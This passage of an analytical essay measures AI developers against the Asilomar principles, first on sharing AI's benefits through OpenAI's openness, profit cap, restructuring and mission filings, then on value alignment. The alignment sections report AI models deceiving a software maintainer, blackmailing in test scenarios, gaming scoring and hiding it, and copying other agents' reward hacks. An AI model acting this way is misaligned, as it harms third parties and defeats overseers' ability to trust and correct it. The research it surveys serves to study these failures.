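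Who is right about this matters less to the case for a waiting period than to the case for a ban. If a new model adds little to research, a developer loses little by not using it there for 60 days. If it adds a great deal, the developer loses more by waiting, but outsiders also have the greatest need for that time to examine the model.

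## Sharing the benefits of AI

Even if developers keep AI under control, someone still has to decide who gains from it. Under Asilomar principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under principle 15, the prosperity it creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power".

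Hardly anyone objects to these sentences, partly because sharing can mean many things. People might share access to the tools, the income from them, ownership of the companies, or a say in decisions, and a company can provide one of these without the others. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) made a similar list in *Democratising AI* because AI companies were promising "democratisation" and meaning different things by it. They warn that the aims can conflict. For example, the public might use its say to restrict a dangerous model and lose access to it as a result. Giving everyone access also isn't always the best way to spread the benefit. A drug-discovery tool that could also design poisons might be limited to a few licensed researchers while everybody gets the medicines.

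### Openness came first

OpenAI's founders originally planned to share AI by publishing it. In its introductory announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In its tax filing for 2016, it said it also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

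When OpenAI wrote its Charter, it still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The first big test came within a year, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions while watching for misuse, and published the full model that November.

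Altman wrote in April 2026 that this had been "a misplaced worry", though it led OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each one. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have known that for certain in advance. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and waiting nine months deprived the public of little. The stronger objection to holding models back is that it often doesn't work for long. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody leaked it within a week.

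The Charter correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but it didn't mention competition as a reason. The GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI did release two models in August 2025 that anyone can download and run, but it keeps its strongest models on its own servers.

Less openness didn't reduce the number of people who could use AI. Anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot, but running a downloaded model takes skill and suitable computers. ChatGPT has probably done more to advance principle 14 than the publication of GPT-2 did.

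### Access

OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. A month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added, but ChatGPT alone reaches about one person in seven every week.

Some of the others cannot use it because they are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Others get a weaker service, because developers charge for their better models and ration the rest. In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), Altman admitted that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted. Developers also restrict some models on purpose. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research, and they must apply for access.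 This resembles the arrangement in the drug-discovery example, and it could benefit people who never use the model.

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI reported that it has as many female users as male users, and more users who earn under $100,000 than over. The income comparison proves very little, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. Even if 5% of workers earned more than that and were ten times as likely to use ChatGPT, most of its users would still earn less. We would learn much more from a breakdown by country, or by who uses the paid version.

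User numbers also don't measure benefit. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide. Still, most people presumably keep using chatbots because they find them useful. Companies have therefore complied well with Principle 14 on access, although those that depend on subscriptions and attention would have wanted a billion users even without the principle.

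### Income

It is much harder to tell whether AI's economic gains are reaching people. In an August 2026 Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. It isn't clear that employers are getting the gains instead, since only 37% of companies in McKinsey's August survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit.

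To tell whether developers are keeping to principle 15, an auditor would need to know how much richer AI has made the world, who received the money, and what share of it counts as "broadly". The principle gives no number, so the verdict on compliance is "too vague to judge", and better studies of employment wouldn't change that.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) tried to specify how much AI companies should share. It proposed that they sign a contract, well before any of them is likely to get extremely rich, to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy by AI could produce them. The contribution would work like an income tax, with brackets set by the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

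| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

1. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of gross world product.
2. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion.
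3. It owes 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. Companies with ordinary levels of success would owe almost nothing under the clause. For example, if gross world product is about $120 trillion today, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the promise would be cheap to make. For a company in 2019, they put the chance of ever earning such a windfall at 1% and the expected cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Their 10% discount rate, taken literally, gives closer to $1.1 billion.) They also thought American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a company's decision by what the company could expect at the time. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later brought him over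 $5.3 billion, and nobody thinks the grant was unlawful just because the company did so well.

Elected governments could instead tax the windfall and spend it, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better overall. But a tax needs a political majority, whereas a campaigner only has to persuade one company at a time to sign a clause, and the donations can go to people in any country. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract, and a company that owes half a trillion dollars can afford a long legal fight.

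No large developer has publicly signed such a clause, probably in part because the argument that signing is cheap weakens as AI improves. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises from $650 million to $13 billion. Signing was therefore cheapest when hardly anyone thought the clause would matter. A company that signs alone also has to explain to investors why they should accept a smaller share of the best outcome than a rival would offer.

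### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI had already adopted a limit that was in some ways stricter. In March 2019 it set up a company under its non-profit to raise the billions it needed for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). It capped each investor's return, at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit.

TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million and reaches the cap at $1 billion. If the stake eventually produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion. If it produced $400 million, 40 times the investment, the non-profit would get nothing from the cap. The structure was a kind of insurance against one company earning a large part of the world's income. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's explanation from 2020 that OpenAI might capture all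 future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft, which announced its investment in July 2019, was not part of the first round, so the well-known 100x cap was not set for it. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. Two years later *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI hadn't announced. At that rate, an 8x cap would pass 100x after 14 years. Investors would then give up returns above the cap only if OpenAI grew extremely fast for a long time, and the public couldn't check these terms because the contracts were private.

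In the May 2025 letter, Altman said that OpenAI would remove the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This reasonably describes how the industry had changed, but it is a weaker argument for removing the cap than it seems. If competition keeps every company's profits down, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing by it. The cap costs them money only if OpenAI comes to dominate, and that is the situation it was meant for.

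Investors care a great deal about that case, since the small chance of an enormous return is much of what they are paying for. Ebrahim reports in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless it converted to a more ordinary company without the cap. OpenAI thought it needed hundreds of billions of dollars more. It may well have been unable to raise that much with the cap in place, but if so, the cap failed the test of retention for the usual reason, which is that keeping it had become expensive.

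### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, swapped its claim on profits above the cap for 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft with roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors with 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, initially to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience", or protection against AI's risks.

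Whether the public gained depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In a hypothetical case, investors could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. This example excludes the warrant and the small stake that the non-profit already had.

| Total value OpenAI produces for its owners | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
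| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the non-profit does better with the shares if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it goes higher. The Foundation gave up most of the money it would have received in an extreme outcome in return for more in moderate ones, and it can spend some of that money now. Outsiders can't work out the real crossover point because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps or the full terms of the warrant. Not For Private Gain objected in November 2025 that the warrant also gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed, although the non-profit's safety committee is supposed to be able to stop a release.

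Ebrahim thinks regulators could have obtained more. When the California health insurer Health Net converted from a non-profit in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. But Health Net was an established insurer, while OpenAI still needed enormous amounts of money from investors who wanted shares in return.

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed some well-qualified hires and grant programmes that fit the mission, but criticised the slow pace. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of serious grant-making, about 0.5% of its wealth. American private foundations generally have to spend 5%, which for the Foundation would be $10 billion. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil. The Foundation had no chief executive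 and had made its first full-time hires only in March.

A new organisation with few staff would probably waste a lot of money if it tried to give away $10 billion in a year, and its wealth is in shares of a company that isn't yet publicly traded. But the slow start is harder to defend given OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman had said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so there may be only a few years in which the money could help people prepare.

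### Shares for the public

Altman has also proposed giving citizens a direct stake through an American public wealth fund, which he outlined in April (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A month later, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), OpenAI was in very preliminary talks to give the US government 5% of the company and hoped other developers would do the same. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

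Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and thought it could pay every American $1,000 a year. By the same reckoning, a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year. Either fund would do much less to fulfill principle 15, which concerns all of humanity. If the payments from the 5% stake were divided among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $4 a year. A national fund may still be worth having, and only a national government can easily collect the shares, but it would distribute the gains of American AI only to Americans. People in other countries use the same models and may lose jobs to them too.

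Holding a stake also changes a government's incentives. Axios pointed out that the US government would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Sharing ownership more widely could therefore weaken independent control, a conflict of the kind that Seger and colleagues describe.

### The mission in the tax filings

American non-profits must describe their mission in a yearly filing, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared OpenAI's filings from 2016 to 2024.

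| Filing for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money, with the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible"; promised to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | No longer wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" but to develop and deploy it itself |
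| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The removal of "safely" got the most attention when journalists noticed it in early 2026. Gioino wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing, but Willison's comparison shows it only in those for 2022 and 2023. The earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI, while the 2024 version doesn't mention safety at all. Ebrahim took the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of product safety.

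That conclusion goes further than the wording supports. OpenAI used the shorter mission in its 2018 Charter, seven years before it submitted the tax filing for 2024, and the Charter has a separate section on long-term safety. Ebrahim is more convincing on accountability. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and it is harder to hold them to a mission that doesn't mention either.

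For shared benefit, the more important deletion in the 2024 filing is the phrase "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", whose removal went almost unnoticed. Without that demanding standard, AGI could count as benefiting all of humanity if it made everyone a dollar richer and a few thousand shareholders richer by trillions. OpenAI may not want such a result, but its stated mission no longer rules it out.

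### A say in decisions

Altman's principles of April 2026 begin with "democratization". He wrote that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He didn't say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, who would receive them or how people would vote. Eleven months earlier, he had used "democratic AI" mainly to mean giving everyone tools and letting users decide how ChatGPT behaves. An older OpenAI statement on planning for AGI had at least called for public consultation on major decisions.

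The principle of "universal prosperity" is no easier to enforce. Altman wrote that governments may need to consider new economic models, and that OpenAI's data centres and huge purchases of computing power come from its belief in prosperity for everyone. Cheaper computing could well help poorer users. But if building data centres counts as sharing prosperity, OpenAI complies by running its business, and no one could show that it had broken the principle. Under the fifth principle, "adaptability", OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, and people can check whether it does so.

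The old non-profit came closer to giving the public a say, because its directors had a duty to humanity and OpenAI had reserved AGI for them to govern. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation lost this right in the restructuring. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee has real power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. But nobody outside OpenAI chose the committee's members. The strongest democratic influence on the company so far has come from the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who used charity law to obtain 20 concessions. They could do so only because OpenAI began as a charity, so this route isn't open to most of its competitors.

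Principle 23 applies most directly to decisions, and it correctly anticipated that power over advanced AI would become a major political issue. Compliance is untested because nobody has built superintelligence. Even when someone does, the wording will be hard to apply, since every company in the race has owners but says it is working for all humanity. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Unlike principle 23, that would give the public a veto, though someone would still have to decide how to ask eight billion people and how much support counts as strong.

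## Aligning AI with human values

Under Asilomar principle 10, designers should build "highly autonomous" AI whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". This task is more basic than holding a public vote on superintelligence, which would mean little if nobody could build a system that followed the result.

Several people who signed the principle wanted to change it. Conn (2017), in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, found "assured" too strong and preferred something like "we'll do our best". Toby Walsh would have cut "highly", because he thought even a slightly autonomous system should fit human values.

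### A goal that leaves something out

In 2017, researchers mostly pictured a machine pursuing a goal that somebody had written down. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped pioneer the idea of value alignment, compared the danger to the story of King Midas. Midas wanted to be rich, but he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, so his food and family turned to gold too.

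In an invented example, a hospital tells a machine to cut patients' average wait. The hospital also wants to treat everyone, and would rather add five minutes to the average wait than turn away one patient a day, but nobody includes this in the goal.

| Plan | Average wait in minutes (the machine's goal) | Patients turned away each day | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
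| Space out the appointments | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn away the slowest cases | 15 | 10 | 65 |
| Treat one patient a day | 0 | 99 | 495 |

The last column is the wait plus five for each patient turned away. A machine that can find only the first two plans is useful, but a more capable machine with the same goal finds the last plan and gets a perfect score while nearly closing the hospital. Researchers therefore expected badly specified goals to become more dangerous as AI improved.

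You could add the missing term, but the hospital also cares about its nurses' hours, honest records and much else. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told Conn that human values are very hard to encode in a programming language, and that people disagree about them and change them over time.

Russell's answer, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), was to stop giving machines fixed goals. He wanted a machine to aim only to satisfy human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to learn about them from what people do. Anca Dragan had described much the same approach to Conn two years earlier.

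Suppose the hospital's machine assigns a 60% chance that turning away the slowest cases would be worth 10 to the hospital, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine asks the manager first, and the manager approves only when the action would help, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore asks, without needing a separate rule that makes it do so.

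The result depends on how uncertain the machine is about the plan and how reliable it estimates the manager to be. Suppose it now estimates a 90% chance that the plan is good and a 30% chance that the manager will give the wrong answer. The expected value of acting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the expected value of asking is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.7, so the machine acts without asking. Russell's design therefore protects people less well when the machine is confident and wrong.

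### What steers a language model

Language model developers took up the part of Russell's proposal that involves learning preferences from human behaviour. They train a reward model on people's choices between answers. But the reward model usually gives each answer a single score and doesn't track how uncertain that score is.

A language model learns a great deal about what people value from its training text, which includes advice columns, court judgments, complaints and apologies. A network can't predict such text well without picking up what people tend to approve of. If you ask a chatbot to shorten hospital waits, you don't normally need to add that the hospital should still treat people. The same text depicts swindlers and murderous robots, so later training has to select which kind of character the model will act like. Developers use several methods for this, and each can leave something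 out.

| What steers the system | Who supplies it | How something gets left out |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal (the 2017 picture) | An engineer | The engineer forgets a term |
| Human feedback | People who compare answers | People prefer answers that flatter them or merely sound right |
| A written constitution or specification | The developer's staff | The text is vague, or the model can recite it without following it |
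| Tasks that a computer can check | Engineers who write the tests | The model passes the tests without doing the job |

OpenAI ran into the problem with human feedback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Users had liked the individual answers but didn't want a model that kept flattering them.

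A constitution, in this sense, is a document that describes how a model should behave and that the developer uses in training. Yuntao Bai, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and writes a better one.
3. The researchers train the model on the better answers.
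4. The model compares further pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices take the place of people's choices about harm when the researchers train the reward model.

In May 2024, OpenAI published the Model Spec, which sets out, among other things, whose instructions come first when OpenAI, the business deploying the model and the user want different things. Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026 and explained the reasons for its rules at much greater length.

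Such a document can change what a model learns from the rest of its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification before giving them the usual examples of good answers. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A set of good answers is therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and those values can lead to different behavior in situations the answers don't cover.

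The idea behind principle 10 has caught on very well, judging by the growing use of the word "alignment" that Wilfley and colleagues found at OpenAI. The Asilomar list is only partly responsible, since Russell and others were already using the term before the conference.

### Did language models refute the early fears?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made some well-known pessimists more optimistic. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about misaligned AI. They had often illustrated the danger with stories of servants who take orders too literally. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares used Mickey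 Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

GPT-4 made few mistakes of this kind. To explain what that proves, Barnett separated three tasks:

- getting an AI to understand what people value;
- getting it to rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can read and use;
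- getting it to pursue the outcomes that people rate highly.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values. He claimed that its researchers had also expected specifying those values to be hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly done it, because anyone could ask the model whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. He did not claim that anyone had solved the problem of getting an AI to pursue those values.

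MIRI replied that the third task had always been the main one. Its 2017 research agenda gives the example of contraception, which people use even though they understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction. An AI could likewise understand what its designers wanted without being motivated to do it.

The history partly supports both sides. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which supports Barnett. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But the passage about contraceptives shows that MIRI's researchers had described two difficulties before language models greatly reduced one of them, so they did not invent their reply after the fact.

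The best evidence for the other difficulty came in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and deceived its maintainer during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. According to its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

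That is roughly the gap between knowing and caring that MIRI had described. But it is only one scenario, in which the model had a hacking task to finish and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. It doesn't show that the model had a private aim. A person absorbed in a task can also do things they would condemn if asked the next day.

The risk that a machine will pursue a goal too literally also remains to some extent. Barnett later narrowed his claim to say that language models usually carry out instructions in the way the user meant. This is true of instructions, but developers also train models with rewards. If an engineer rewarded an agent only for shorter hospital waits, training would favour whatever lowered that number, and the last row of the hospital table would be a danger again. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to raise a test score, though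 nobody had meant the test as an instruction to break in.

The two camps have hardly moved. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. But he remained very worried about future models. These views are consistent, so good behaviour today is weaker evidence about future models than Barnett's side would like. It does count against the specific fear that a general AI would take every request literally, like a genie.

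### What alignment training carries over

If values depend on training, a developer needs to know whether a model that behaves well in one situation will behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model reads company emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

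The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
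| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model saw thousands of examples of the right choice in almost the same situation but improved only a little. It learnt much more from examples that included good reasons. The advice conversations in the last row worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI in them only advises someone about their problem and never has to act.

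Claude produced the advice by drafting answers and then rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so most of the reduction in misbehaviour came from the quality of the reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues also think they know why the Claude 4 models had misbehaved. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so when faced with tools and a dramatic plot, they fell back on what they had absorbed about AI from pretraining, including a lot of science fiction. Two results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvements also survived later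 reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's shorter post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence of good behavior in general, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

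*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts less with Kutasov and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they report the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their own first attempt generalised badly.

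*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the best evidence for optimism. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could see whether they were making progress, which developers cannot do for a fault that nobody has noticed.

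Kutasov and colleagues similarly don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that a model could give one answer about what "Claude" believes and another about what it believes itself, so it had not fully taken on the character they were trying to teach.

### "Can be assured"

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a fault developers have known about for years. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives several of the rates for 20 models, and InternetUA's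 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports others.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
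| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't always predict how much a model cheats from its developer. The large differences between models of broadly similar ability also suggest that training can do a lot to reduce cheating. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a user whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating much more often.

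In an earlier British test, the two leading companies ranked in the opposite order. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute caught all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*). The institute warned that cheating doesn't prove a humanlike intention to deceive. The models were older and the tasks different, so the difference between the two tests' figures doesn't measure progress.

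Even the best of these rates is far too high for a developer to be confident that a model won't cheat. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated independently in 0.8% of tasks, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it would be about 98%. To be 95% confident that a model cheats less than once in 1,000 tasks, a developer would need about 3,000 test runs without a cheat. Getting below one in a million would take about three million. Even at that rate, a model used by a billion people would still cheat many times.

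This arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. When the UK institute reran its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. It is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain if the models did not suspect a test.

Bengio was therefore right about "assured". No developer can comply with a strict reading of the principle, yet all of them release models. His alternative would have been too easy to meet, because a company can nearly always say that it did its best.

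### "Throughout their operation"

This phrase has become more important since it was drafted, because a system that behaves well in testing can behave differently when its circumstances change. Anthropic learnt this from its own security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them real internet access.

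Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It reached this judgment even though the models had mistakenly been given false information and their assignment was to break into simulated systems. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It judged the separate British incident more harshly, calling Claude's conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty".

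Anthropic was assessing its own products, but the findings are unflattering. They also show how a model can fail to meet principle 10 without having unusual goals. A model that has been told a situation is fictional should stop when it sees evidence that the situation is real.

Circumstances also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their work. When the agents were told that the system accepts any work that passes the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that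 had earlier seen an empty record.

Catching the cheat helped much less than one would hope, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid varied only what the agents saw, which shows that the exposure caused the cheating. It doesn't show how common such exposure is in ordinary office work.

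A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating and release a model that cheats most of the time when it is among other agents. Principle 10 covers this if "operation" means the way people actually use the system, but it doesn't mention testing for it.

### Five concrete problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, appeared seven months before Asilomar and was much more specific about how AI might go wrong. It described five kinds of accident, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot, and proposed experiments on each. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

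| Problem | The cleaning robot | A proposed experiment | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because this is quicker | Have an agent move a block through rooms full of vases that nobody has told it to protect | Changed form |
| Reward hacking | Stops itself seeing the mess, so that it finds none | Build worlds in which an agent can falsify its own perceptions | Recurred |
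| Scalable oversight | Has to handle unfamiliar objects when its owner can't check every decision | Give an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes and see whether it still learns | Recurred |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build toy worlds with disasters that a careful agent could foresee | Mattered less at first |
| Distributional shift | Uses habits from an office on a factory floor | Build a speech recogniser that can tell when noise or an accent makes it unreliable | Changed form |

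Reward hacking recurred almost exactly as the paper described it. An agent that tampers with a scoring program is like the paper's robot that stopped itself from seeing the mess. Reward hacking may also lead to more serious misconduct. An Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, found this in models that had learnt to cheat in training.

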